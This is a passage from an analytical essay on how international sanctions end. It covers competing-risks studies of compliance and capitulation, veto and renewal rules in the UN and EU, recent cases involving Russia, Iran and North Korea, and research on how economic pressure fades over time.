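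If donors are so hard to replace, it is less obvious why the effect should diminish. Jeong argues that target governments adjust to the damage. A government might do so without a new donor, for instance by cutting spending on people whose support it does not need. The effect could also diminish because the governments most dependent on aid give in early, leaving a tougher group in the later years even if no government has adjusted.

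### Compliance and capitulation as separate endings

Most of this research treated all endings the same, although a variable that makes the target give in may have no effect on whether the sender gives up. A competing-risks model estimates a separate hazard for each kind of ending. In the invented data, the first-year hazard of 40 percent consists of 30 percent for compliance by the target and 10 percent for capitulation by the sender.

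The chance of compliance within three years then depends on both hazards, because an episode that ends in capitulation can't later end in compliance. The chance is 42 percent, which is 30 percent in the first year, plus 20 percent of the 60 percent of episodes still running after that year, plus nothing in the third. The same calculation gives 22 percent for capitulation, and the remaining 36 percent of episodes are still running after three years.

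Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020) used this approach in *The termination of international sanctions* and found that the two endings had quite different causes. Targets were more likely to comply if their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to capitulate if they were politically aligned with the target or had a change of leader.

Drezner found that sanctions between friendly states were shorter, but his regression did not distinguish between sanctions that ended because the target conceded and those that ended because the sender gave up. Sanctions would be shorter if friendly targets conceded sooner, but also if friendly senders gave up sooner, which is what Attia and colleagues found. Drezner's separate regressions on concessions remain evidence that allies concede more. The 41 percent cut in length adds little to that evidence, because nobody knows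 which ending produced it.

Caetano and colleagues studied sanctions that began between 1994 and 2018. For each year of each sanction, they recorded whether it continued, ended in compliance or ended in capitulation, which gave them 2,459 observations. By 2018, 362 sanctions had ended. That is about 15 endings for every 100 years of sanctions, roughly 11 through compliance and four through capitulation.

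Caetano and colleagues count 76 percent of the endings as compliance. *The Termination of International Sanctions*, the page of a German research project at GIGA, reports that the target acquiesced completely in less than a third of cases. The two projects cover different sanctions, but much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Caetano and colleagues count partial successes and negotiated settlements as compliance, and only outright failures as capitulation. Their data would therefore record compliance even if the sender had tired of the sanctions and settled for a token concession.

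Exponentiating their coefficients gives the factor by which each variable multiplies the odds of an ending in a given year, relative to the sanction continuing. Estimates marked "n.s." are not significant at the 10 percent level.

| | Odds of compliance | Odds of capitulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: United States (compared with other single states) | × 0.49 | × 0.35 |
| Sender: UN | × 0.69 (n.s.) | × 0.15 |
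| Sender: coalition | × 0.69 (n.s.) | × 1.55 (n.s.) |
| Trade sanctions only (compared with a mixture) | × 1.59 | × 3.38 |
| Financial sanctions only | × 2.29 | × 1.71 (n.s.) |
| Travel sanctions only | × 1.65 (n.s.) | × 5.18 |
| One more coup in the target country | × 1.43 | × 0.59 (n.s.) |
| Target's income per head twice as high | × 0.90 (n.s.) | × 0.68 |
| First two years (compared with after the eighth) | × 1.19 (n.s.) | × 5.50 |

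The UN almost never abandoned its sanctions without a concession. This fits Drezner's view that institutions discourage backsliding, although the data cover only the Security Council's formal decisions.

The row on coalitions matters most for ad hoc backsliding. Its estimates suggest less compliance and more capitulation, as Drezner would expect, but both are too uncertain to support his theory. The 95 percent range is 0.41 to 1.18 for compliance and 0.83 to 2.91 for capitulation.

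Caetano and colleagues conclude that some targeted sanctions, including financial ones, seem more effective than trade sanctions. This would count against Drezner's criticism of targeted sanctions, but the comparison is not very reliable. Both kinds did better than mixed packages, and the difference between their coefficients, 0.37, is less than twice the standard error of either. Senders also choose their instruments, and may use financial sanctions alone for modest demands and combine several kinds in the disputes they expect to be hardest.

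The same choice could explain the result for travel bans. Felbermayr and colleagues found that senders are less likely to lift travel sanctions, but here travel bans on their own were far more likely to end in capitulation than mixed packages, which senders probably reserve for serious disputes. The estimate is also very imprecise, ranging from 1.4 to 19.

Caetano and colleagues found that richer targets were no less likely to comply, whereas Attia and colleagues had found that economic conditions mattered for compliance but not for capitulation. Caetano and colleagues note that the earlier study covered only American and EU sanctions and used different explanatory variables. Their own model includes an index of how equally a country distributes its resources, which strongly predicts compliance. Because richer countries often score better on such indexes, it could absorb part of the effect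 of income.

The last row of the table suggests that capitulation mostly happens early. After eight years, its odds are less than a fifth of what they were in the first two. Compliance shows no such trend, with odds that are lowest between the fifth and eighth years and somewhat higher before and after, although most of these differences are not significant. A single Weibull curve fitted to all endings would average these two patterns and might well be nearly flat, like Drezner's.

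The hazard can fall over time even if governments do not grow more stubborn, because the sanctions that are easier to end tend to drop out first. Suppose that half of 1,000 sanctions have a 50 percent chance of ending in any year and the other half have a 10 percent chance, and that these chances never change. In the first year 300 end, or 30 percent. Only 250 of the remaining 700 have the higher chance of ending, so 170 end in the second year, or 24 percent. In the third year the figure is 19 percent. Controlling for the target and the type of sanction removes some of this effect, but no dataset measures everything that makes a dispute quick or slow to end.

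Caetano and colleagues' competing-risks model assumes that the hazard of the sender capitulating is independent of the hazard of the target complying. This is a weakness because a sender close to giving up may accept a small concession so that it can announce success. A rise in the chance of capitulation would then appear in the results as compliance.

### Punishing a leader instead of a country

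When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, President Clinton said, "We have no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia." McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, treated such statements as a strategy in which a state announces that it will refuse to cooperate with a particular leader and will resume cooperation as soon as that leader is gone.

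The model starts from a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each country gets 3 units a year if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. A country that exploits a cooperating partner gets 4 that year. If the punishment for this is permanent and falls on the whole country, a country does at least as well by cooperating as long as it values a unit next year at half a unit today or more.

If the punishment applies only to the leader who broke the agreement, citizens gain 1 unit a year by replacing that leader, because their payoff rises from 2 back to 3. If a unit next year is worth 0.9 units today, all those future gains are worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 9 units, today. Citizens will remove the leader if their loss from doing so is less than 9 units. They might lose only 2 units by holding an election, so the punishment would be short. If removal requires a revolution, they might lose 20, so they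 would keep the leader and the punishment would last until the leader died or lost power for some other reason.

The risk of removal makes accountable leaders more trustworthy. If holding office is worth 3 units a year, such a leader will cooperate even if they value a unit next year at only a quarter of a unit today. McGillivray and Smith therefore expect punishments of accountable leaders to be rare and brief, and punishments of dictators to last as long as the dictator stays in power.

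Jordan is one of their examples. The Gulf states cut economic ties with it after the Gulf War because it had refused to enforce the sanctions on Iraq. After King Hussein died in February 1999, the same states quickly offered money and trade to his successor, Abdullah, who changed few if any of Jordan's policies. Yet Jordan had received payments for joining the sanctions on Iraq. It may have taken part formally but enforced little, and a list of coalition members would not show this.

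McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, tested a related theory on 47 sanctions events. They argue that a new dictator may depend on a quite different coalition of supporters from the last one, while successive democratic leaders answer to much the same electorate. They found that a change of leader in a non-democratic sender or target was strongly related to the end of sanctions, but a change of leader in a democracy was not.

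This only partly supports the theory that senders punish individual leaders. If they did, sanctions on a democracy should also end when it replaces its leader. There may have been few chances to observe this, because the theory predicts that accountable leaders will seldom provoke sanctions.

### Do new leaders in democracies matter?

McGillivray and Stam found that leadership change in democratic senders had no effect on how long sanctions last. Attia and colleagues found that new leaders make senders more likely to capitulate, even though the senders they studied, the United States and the European Union, are democratic. The studies disagree much less about targets. Changes of dictator, political volatility and coups, which overlap, were all associated with sanctions ending earlier.

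Counting all endings together could have hidden the effect on senders. Suppose a sanction has a 12 percent chance of ending in compliance and a 4 percent chance of ending in capitulation in an ordinary year. A new president is more willing to drop an inherited policy, which raises the chance of capitulation to 8 percent. The target sees this and waits, so the chance of compliance falls to 8 percent. The total is 16 percent in both years. A study of all endings would show no change, while a competing-risks study would show that the chance of capitulation had doubled.

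Sample size may matter as well. McGillivray and Stam had 47 events, divided among democratic and non-democratic senders and targets. Probably few involved a democratic sender that changed its leader while sanctions were in force, so the two researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The grain embargo is a clear instance of what Attia and colleagues describe. Reagan promised in the 1980 campaign to lift it, and did so three months after taking office. On the target's side, Israel accepted American terms in 1992 only after its voters had replaced Shamir. These two cases are enough to rule out the claim that democratic leadership changes never matter. For Western senders, the finding of Attia and colleagues is a better guide than the earlier study's because it separates capitulation from compliance. Their data did not include non-democratic senders, so it cannot replace the earlier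 study's result for them.

The link between coups and compliance is also hard to interpret because some sanctions are imposed in response to a coup, with the stated aim of a return to elected government. Caetano and colleagues found that sanctions to promote democracy had about two and a half times the usual odds of compliance. If juntas often hold elections after a few years anyway, some of the transitions counted as compliance would have happened without sanctions.

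### Timing the members instead of the sanction

All these studies measure how long a sanction or dispute lasts, not how long each member stays in a coalition. Drezner's cooperation variable and Caetano and colleagues' coalition variable describe a coalition only at its start. Even a precise estimate of zero effect for these variables would show only that coalition sanctions last about as long as other sanctions, not how quickly coalitions lose members.

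In a duration study, the first section's hypothetical ban on machine tools counts as one episode that did not end in the third year, even though four of the eight senders left that year. The study therefore does not record the largest change in the coalition's history. If the researcher instead treats each member as a case, the hazard of departure is 50 percent in the third year and zero for the next six.

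It can be hard to tell when a partner has left a sanctions coalition. The European Union lifted its sanctions on Cuba in June 2008, against American wishes, while the American embargo stayed in force. A researcher could record this as the end of a separate European episode or as a partner's departure. Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How Do International Sanctions End?*, use Cuba to argue that termination is a process of moves back and forth rather than a single event. A survival model needs one end date, but there are several possible dates when a sender eases its sanctions, tightens them again and finally repeals them.

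A researcher studying membership would also need to distinguish backsliding, in which a state leaves while its partners continue, from cases in which all the partners lift the sanctions together because the target has complied. Members could not be treated as independent cases, because one departure may cause the next. The model would therefore need to include the number of partners still in the coalition, updated each year. If Drezner is right about backsliding, the hazard of leaving should rise as that number falls, but rise less where an international institution supports the sanctions.

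## Expiry dates, renewal votes and monitoring bodies

A government's ability to end joint sanctions depends largely on the legal default, meaning what happens to a measure if the senders fail to agree. In some cases one government can end the sanctions for the whole coalition, while in others it cannot end them even if nearly every other member agrees.

### Who has to agree

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If the Council imposes sanctions without an end date, lifting them requires a new resolution, so one permanent member can keep them in force even if the other fourteen members want them lifted. International lawyers call this a reverse veto. The embargo on Iraq worked this way in the 1990s. The Council reviewed it every sixty days, but the embargo stayed in place when members disagreed.

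When UN Security Council sanctions have an expiry date, a permanent member can use its veto to end them rather than to stop them from being lifted. The Council's sanctions on people who obstructed Mali's peace agreement had to be renewed every year. In August 2023 thirteen members voted to renew them, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended.

EU sanctions usually have an expiry date too, and renewing them requires unanimity among the 27 members. Any member can block renewal by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Lifting the sanctions early also requires unanimity, so between renewals a single member can keep them in place, much as a single veto can prevent the UN from lifting a measure with no end date.

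A snapback clause restores sanctions that the senders have already lifted. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, contained the best-known one. Any state in the agreement could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to carry it out. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that gave notice could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions without anyone else's consent.

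| | To keep or restore the sanctions | To end them or keep them lifted |
|---|---|---|
| UN measure with no end date | No vote needed | Nine of 15 Council members and no veto |
| EU measure at its expiry date | All 27 members, apart from any that abstain | One member that votes against renewal |
| Snapback under resolution 2231 | One permanent member that gives notice and uses its veto | Nine of 15 Council members and no veto, within thirty days |

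The default matters more in a large group. Suppose renewing some sanctions requires 27 governments to agree unanimously, and each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to end them, whatever the others want. On average fewer than three want to end them, but the chance that none does is 0.9²⁷, or about 6 percent. If every objector voted against renewal, the sanctions would have about a 94 percent chance of lapsing. Now suppose the sanctions have no end date, lifting them requires all 27 governments to agree, and each has a 90 percent chance of wanting to lift them. The chance of lifting them is also about 6 percent.

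Real EU sanctions survive far more often than this because governments bargain. A government that objects to a renewal usually wants something in return for its vote, and whether sanctions lapse or continue by default determines which governments can make such demands.

### Design and duration in the IST data

Attia and Grauvogel used their IST dataset to study how the design of sanctions affects how long they last. Sanctions were shorter when they clearly stated what the target had to do to end them. They lasted significantly longer when the sender changed its goals or invested in monitoring.

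*Easier In Than Out*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported that senders had lifted around 85 percent of 292 cases by 2018, whereas the share in IST is just over 73 percent of 399. That left about 44 cases still running in the earlier count, compared with up to 108 in IST. The later collection therefore seems to have added more unfinished cases than finished ones, perhaps partly because it includes sanctions already in place in 1990. The earlier paper also reports that less than half of imposed sanctions ended with some degree of compliance, so a high rate of lifting is little evidence of success.

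Clear requirements could shorten sanctions by showing the target a way out and making it harder for the sender to raise its demands later. But clear requirements are probably easiest to write when the sender wants something simple, such as the release of a prisoner, and those disputes might end quickly anyway. In a thesis on all 245 American sanctions regimes in IST, Hedman found that clear requirements went with a higher chance of success, especially for newly imposed sanctions. This offers some support for a real effect, because success should not have risen if clear requirements only made senders give up sooner. Simple demands could still explain both the shorter sanctions and the higher chance of success.

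The finding on changed goals has a different weakness, because a sanction that ends quickly leaves little time for anyone to change its goals. Suppose 50 sanctions last one year and 50 last five, and senders change their goals in the third year in 20 of the five-year cases. Those 20 last five years on average and the other 80 last two and a half, even though changing the goals did not prolong any of them. A researcher can avoid this error by counting a sanction's goals as changed only from the date of the change.

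Hedman found that expiry dates had no significant effect on whether sanctions succeeded. This is weak evidence about coalitions, because an American president can usually renew sanctions alone. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, the legal basis for many American sanctions, every year since 1979. An expiry date is a much weaker constraint when one person can extend it than when 27 governments must agree.

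### Does monitoring prolong sanctions?

Senders may fund monitoring because they are determined to see sanctions succeed, in which case they would keep the sanctions going even without inspectors. Grauvogel and Attia note in their review of earlier research that senders are more determined when the issue matters more to them. Senders also need inspectors more when compliance is hard to verify, as with a nuclear programme, and such disputes tend to be difficult to settle.

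Monitoring could also lengthen sanctions directly. When inspectors find violations, they give new evidence to those who oppose lifting the sanctions. Grauvogel and Attia cite a 1994 study for the idea that senders are more likely to keep sanctions they have already invested a lot in, since ending them would waste the investment.

But monitoring can also make sanctions easier to end. In January 2016 UN nuclear inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps it had promised, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day. Without the inspectors, the senders would have had to trust Iran's word or wait.

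The senders' determination seems the likelier explanation for much of the link in the IST data, because a government has little reason to pay to monitor a sanction it hardly cares about. Showing this would require cases in which a monitoring body was set up or closed for reasons unrelated to that determination.

### Lifting sanctions in steps

Senders often lift sanctions in stages rather than all at once. Grauvogel and Attia studied this process in Zimbabwe, which the EU had sanctioned in 2002 over human rights violations. The EU began removing people and companies from its sanctions list in 2010, resumed aid in 2012, and suspended most of its other measures in 2013, but kept those on President Robert Mugabe and his wife. The ruling party said the whole country was still under sanctions as long as its president was. Others considered the sanctions over, because the remaining measures had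 no effect.

Belgium pushed to take diamond companies off the list because of its commercial interests, the Netherlands wanted to reward political reform, and Britain wanted to keep the sanctions as a protest against continuing abuses. A list of names makes this kind of bargaining easy, since a government can ask to remove one company without opposing the sanctions as a whole.

Some measures stop working before anyone repeals them. UN sanctions on Libya, for example, became dormant years before the Security Council formally lifted them. Others return after being lifted, as EU measures against Fiji and Togo did.

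### The European Union's sanctions on Russia

The EU has two main sets of sanctions on Russia. The economic sanctions restrict trade, finance and energy, and the individual listings impose asset freezes and travel bans. For years each set was due to expire every six months, so a government that wanted a concession had four deadlines a year to use.

In December 2025 the EU removed the most valuable measure, a freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank reserves, from this renewal cycle. After that, one government could no longer release the reserves by refusing to renew the sanctions. The EU used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency economic power that needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 members with 65 percent of the EU's population. It argued that returning the money would threaten Europe's economy. Hungary and Slovakia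 voted against the decision, and Hungary's government called it unlawful because EU foreign policy normally requires unanimity.

EU leaders then agreed in June 2026 to renew the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six. On 25 June the member governments, through the Council of the EU, extended them to 31 July 2027, according to BlackSeaNews' *Офіційно*. ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) attributes this first twelve-month renewal to a change of government in Hungary, and describes the old six-month votes as an opportunity for blackmail.

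The individual listings caused a harder fight that September because some governments wanted to remove two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, and Latvia refused. Ambassadors could not agree, so they extended the listings for one week, as Meduza's *The EU extends its Russia sanctions list for just one week* (2026) reports. Without a deal by midnight on 22 September, every listing would have lapsed and the owners would have regained access to their frozen assets, according to h.ua's *Посли ЄС погодили продовження санкцій проти Росії на 3 роки* (2026).

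Latvia gave way that day, and both men came off the list. The Council of the EU's *Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026) confirms that the Council extended the listings for 36 months, to 22 September 2029. They still cover more than 3,000 people and organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions tightened until 2029, targeting 3,000 linked to Russia's war* (2026).

The removals of Usmanov and Fridman had little to do with Russia's conduct in Ukraine. France wanted Usmanov off the list as part of a prisoner release with Azerbaijan, according to Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) names Luxembourg as the other government behind the request, but h.ua names Slovakia and reports that Fridman was suing Luxembourg for $16 billion.

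Both sides could have let the listings lapse, but Latvia conceded because it had more to lose. It wanted strong sanctions, and a lapse would have ended about 3,000 listings over a dispute about two. Slovakia's government, a frequent critic of the sanctions, had less to lose. A renewal vote therefore gives the strongest position to whichever government minds a lapse least. If the listings had been open-ended, France and its partners would have needed Latvia's consent to remove anyone, and Latvia could have waited.

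The longer term now gives Latvia something close to that position until 2029. Six-month renewals would have required five more votes before then, each a chance to bargain. For the supporters of sanctions, avoiding those votes was probably worth giving up two names, although Ukraine's foreign ministry called the decision shameful.

Some member states also restored part of what the EU had given up. Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) reports that all three Baltic states put both men on their own national lists. It also reports that Latvia and Estonia abstained from the EU vote, whereas the Brussels Times reports that Belgium abstained and Latvia planned to.

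Longer renewals do not help the EU adopt new sanctions, which still require unanimity. In July 2026 a series of veto threats left a new package "significantly watered down", according to Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026). Members could still agree on some additions, and the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026) announced 113 new listings on 16 November, aimed at Russia's war finances and the shadow fleet that carries its oil.

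Long renewals have not become standard either. In October the EU extended its separate sanctions over Russia's hybrid activities, such as attempts to destabilise EU members, by only one year (the Council of the EU's *Russia’s hybrid activities* (2026)). On 1 December it renewed the legal framework for its global human rights sanctions for five years, but the names listed under it only until 8 December 2027, so the framework can remain in force after all the listings have expired (the Council of the EU's *Human Rights* (2026)).

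The legal sanctions on Russia remained in place and became harder to undo. The coalition weakened somewhat, since its members no longer agree on exactly whom to sanction. The renewals do not show how well the sanctions are enforced.

### The snapback on Iran

France, Germany and Britain notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was seriously violating the nuclear agreement. They acted shortly before the snapback clause was due to expire on 18 October. The clause was written so that Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, and the sanctions did return.

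On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. It got four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, with nine against and two abstentions. The resolution was five votes short, so France and Britain did not need their vetoes. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time, and the EU restored its own nuclear sanctions two days later.

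Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European governments had not fulfilled their own obligations under the agreement and had skipped steps in its procedure for settling disputes, so their notice had no legal force. On 18 October they joined Iran in a letter declaring that resolution 2231 had expired, along with all its restrictions. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, had already predicted "two parallel realities", with the sanctions back in only one of them.

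Such objections can succeed if enough governments share them. When the United States tried to use the same clause in August 2020, most Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement in 2018, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. The Europeans had a better claim in 2025 because they had never left, and far more of the Council supported them. Russia and China were nearly alone on the Council in objecting, but they matter more to Iran than most of the states that voted against them.

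The restored measures include an arms embargo and restrictions on nuclear and missile technology, but no general ban on buying Iranian oil. China, which rejects the measures, could therefore keep buying the oil without breaching them. The sanctions also need a committee and a panel of experts to oversee them. UN sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so Russia and China can obstruct this oversight even though they could not stop the snapback.

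The snapback restored the UN sanctions legally without restoring the coalition that had supported them. Russia and China had voted for the strictest of these sanctions in 2010, but in 2025 they denied that they were in force. UN enforcement was therefore weak from the start. The pressure added by the snapback would be difficult to measure, since the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted Iran's trade far more directly.

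### The expert panel on North Korea

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel that monitored them needed its mandate renewed every year. The Council created the panel in 2009, and its eight experts investigated and reported on violations. Russia could end the monitoring on its own by vetoing a renewal, even though it could not end the sanctions without the consent of the United States, France and Britain.

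On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to extend the mandate of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions themselves, which would have let Russia end them by vetoing their renewal. The panel closed on 30 April. It had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons, and in its last days it told the Council's sanctions committee that debris found in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean missile.

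In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement. Its first report, in May 2025, estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024. A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers abroad.

No permanent member can veto the new team, but it has less authority than the panel had. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts and worked for the whole Council, so its findings were harder to dismiss as one side's claims. The new team consists only of governments that already support the sanctions. It can publish what its members' intelligence services know, but it cannot invoke a UN mandate when it asks other states for information.

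Enforcement weakened in this case while the law stayed the same. Russia voted for these sanctions, most recently in 2017, and has not formally left the coalition, but it now buys weapons that the sanctions forbid North Korea to sell.

Although Russia ended the panel against the wishes of the most determined senders, its closure does not provide the test of monitoring that the IST data lack. The sanctions would have continued with or without the panel, because any of three permanent members could block their removal. The closure can only help to show whether monitoring affects compliance, and even that is difficult because the panel is no longer there to count violations.

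## How economic pressure weakens over time

Sanctions can lose force even while every coalition member enforces them, because the target adapts to the lost trade. Datasets on sanctions duration and coalition participation do not record this weakening, because no law changes and no government leaves the coalition.

### How a target adjusts

A target's firms usually start by looking for new suppliers and customers. Some of the resulting trade is sanctions busting, but much of it is legal trade with countries that never joined the sanctions. Firms can also make do with substitutes, such as older machines. Producing the missing goods at home generally takes longer because it requires new factories and skills. Over several years, the structure of the whole economy can change. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions on Iran raised production in some of its agricultural sectors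 by up to 30 percent.

Governments can help firms hit by sanctions. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western sanctions on particular Russian firms caused modest and temporary losses of revenue and jobs, according to the University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023). The firms reorganised subsidiaries, changed their supply chains or sought state support. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which the sanctioned firms gained on average because the government subsidised them. Somebody has to pay for such subsidies, so a firm's recovery does not prove that the country has escaped the cost.

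Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012), in *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, use standard trade theory to argue that sanctions do the most harm at the start. In an invented example, a country has an income of 100 units a year under free trade. An embargo on all its trade cuts this to 70 in the first year, because its farms and factories are still set up to produce for export. As workers and capital move into goods the country used to import, income recovers to 75, then 80, and from the fourth year stays at 85. The policy that the sender objects to is worth 20 units a year to the government, which is less than the country's lost income in the first two years but more than its lost income from the fourth year on.

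In the first year, the government gets the equivalent of 90 units if it defies the sanctions and 100 if it gives in. From the fourth year, defiance is worth 105, so the government has no reason to concede. Dizaji and van Bergeijk add that an economy that has adapted to sanctions must pay to adapt back. If that costs 10 units in the year the country complies, giving in becomes even less attractive.

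A government that looks ahead might not concede even in the first year, when the harm peaks. It loses 10 units by defying the sanctions in the first year and 5 in the second, breaks even in the third, and gains 5 in every later year. If it values a unit next year at 0.9 units today, the gains are worth about 36 units and the losses about 15, so it holds out from the beginning. If it values next year's unit at only 0.5, the losses are far larger than the gains, so it gives in at once. The early peak in harm therefore matters most for governments that are impatient or fear losing power soon. The peak may come later if the target has stockpiled, as Italy did in 1935.

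### When successes happen

Dizaji and van Bergeijk wanted to explain a pattern in the HSE data on sanctions since 1945:

| Length of episode | Share of failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 17% | 41% |
| 1–2 years | 6% | 14% |
| 2–3 years | 15% | 9% |
| Longer | 62% | 37% |

Fifty-five percent of the successes came within two years. The chance of success in a particular year has to be estimated. If a third of all episodes succeed, roughly the share in the HSE data, then 41 of 300 episodes would succeed in the first year, or 14 percent. For episodes still running, the chance would be 6 percent in the second year and 5 percent in the third.

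Dizaji and van Bergeijk acknowledge that the table counts sanctions still in force as failures, although some may yet succeed. This inflates the number of long failures but distorts the yearly estimates less.

### The model of Iran

To see whether adjustment could produce this pattern, Dizaji and van Bergeijk built a statistical model of Iran's economy and politics. They chose Iran because other researchers had recently built similar models of its economy, and because the debate about sanctioning it was mainly qualitative. In the years before the 2012 oil boycott, oil accounted for 83 percent of Iran's exports, 34 percent of government revenue and 24 percent of GDP.

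The model is a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from its own past values and those of all the others. Researchers can use it to trace how a sudden change in one variable affects the rest year by year, which economists call an impulse response. Here the change was a fall in Iran's oil and gas income per person, used to represent a boycott. The political variable was the Polity score, which rates how democratic or autocratic a country's institutions are.

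Dizaji and van Bergeijk first estimated 20 small models with different combinations of variables. Most showed economic damage that wore off within ten years, and a political effect that became less favourable to democracy over time. They then combined the variables that had performed best in one larger model, which gave these results:

| | Response to the fall in oil and gas income |
|---|---|
| Government consumption | Falls for seven years, then recovers |
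| Imports | Fall for four years, significantly only in the second and third |
| Investment | Falls for five years |
| Income per head | Falls for five years, and the loss is not significant after the sixth |
| Democracy score | Rises, significantly only in the first year, and turns negative in the seventh |

The published version, *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions* (2013), added a second measure of democracy. In that version, the political effect is significant for the first two years and turns negative after six to seven years.

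The late negative effect is weak evidence that sanctions eventually backfire. In the 2012 version, the effect never became statistically significant within the ten years simulated. Each equation in the larger model also had 21 coefficients to estimate from only about 43 usable years of data.

A more basic problem is that the model simulates a one-time shock to oil income, which can then recover, while a lasting embargo keeps oil income down. Some of the recovery in the model may therefore come from returning oil income rather than from adjustment by Iranian firms or consumers.

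The timing also fits the theory poorly. The political effect faded after a year or two, but income per head was still significantly lower in the sixth year. If economic harm pushes a government towards reform, something else must have stopped the push while the harm continued. The government may have found ways to protect its supporters or suppress its opponents, but the model has no variables for either.

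Dizaji and van Bergeijk predicted in *Could Iranian sanctions work?* (2013), a summary for general readers, that sanctions could soften Iran's position only in the short run. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, about three years after the oil boycott, but had already signed an interim agreement in November 2013. The prediction is hard to judge because their model measured democracy, while the countries imposing sanctions mainly wanted nuclear concessions.

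### Stubborn targets or fading pressure?

The yearly success rate of sanctions can fall even if the pressure never changes, because the targets most likely to give in tend to do so first. Suppose senders keep sanctions on 1,000 targets until each one gives in. Half are responsive, with a 50 percent chance of giving in each year, and the other half are stubborn, with a 5 percent chance. Over time, stubborn targets make up a growing share of those still under sanctions, so the success rate among the remaining targets falls.

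| Year | Responsive targets left | Stubborn targets left | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 275 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 250 | 475 | 149 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 451 | 85 | 14.8% |

By the tenth year the rate is about 5 percent, because almost every responsive target has already given in.

If all 1,000 targets were instead alike and adjusted at the same speed, so that each one's chance of conceding fell from 27.5 to 20.5 to 14.8 percent, the number of successes each year would be the same. A table of successes by year, like the one from the HSE data, therefore fits both explanations equally well.

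Which explanation is right matters to a sender in the fourth year of an embargo. Closing off the target's new suppliers could restore some of the original chance of success if the pressure has faded, but it would achieve much less if the remaining targets were always stubborn.

Older sanctions may succeed less often because the economic harm fades or because long episodes tend to involve stubborn targets. Separating these explanations would require a yearly estimate of the harm in each episode. If success became less likely with age even where the harm stayed constant, that would point to stubborn targets. Researchers could also compare several episodes involving the same target, since some of its stubbornness should carry over from one dispute to the next.

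The most useful cases would be those in which an old sanction suddenly began to hurt more for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Cuba, for example, lost Soviet support around 1991, when the American embargo was about thirty years old, and still did not give in. That suggests stubbornness, although one case is not enough to tell how common it is.

### Two meta-analyses

Many studies have estimated how the duration of sanctions affects their success, with conflicting results. A meta-analysis combines these estimates and tests whether the published ones are a biased selection. Two meta-analyses reached apparently opposite conclusions.

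Demena, Benalcazar Jativa and colleagues (2021), in *Does research on economic sanctions suffer from publication bias?*, examined 36 studies published between 1985 and 2018. They looked at whether the success of sanctions depends on their duration, earlier trade links between sender and target, and prior relations between the two. All three seemed to affect success as theory predicts, but the published results were heavily biased. After correcting for the bias, which had grown over time, Demena and colleagues found no significant effect of any of the three.

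Demena and van Bergeijk (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions*, extended this work to 37 studies with 334 estimates, 77 of them for duration. They still found bias, which they rated modest to substantial, but this time all three effects were significant. Success was more likely with shorter sanctions, stronger trade links and better prior relations.

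The test for bias relies on the precision of each estimate. An estimate with a standard error of 0.5 has to be about 1 unit from zero to be statistically significant, while one with a standard error of 0.1 has to be only about 0.2 units away. If journals favour significant results, the imprecise estimates they publish will tend to be large. Precise estimates will still cluster around the true effect, or close to zero if there is no effect.

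Both conclusions can be true because the studies addressed different questions. The 2021 study estimated one underlying effect for each variable across all kinds of research. The 2025 study used up to 27 characteristics of the research, including the dataset, the control variables and the authors' discipline, to predict what a particular kind of study would find. Suppose ten studies using one method find an effect of −0.3 and ten using another find +0.3. The average effect is zero, but separating the studies by method shows two opposite effects.

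For their main 2025 estimate, Demena and van Bergeijk chose a "best practice" profile based largely on the most common features of the literature, such as HSE data and a logit model (a method for yes-or-no outcomes). The predicted effects were 0.111 for trade links, 0.695 for prior relations and −0.012 for duration. The duration estimate depends heavily on the profile, as the predicted effect was −0.948 for a study with none of the characteristics retained in the duration model.

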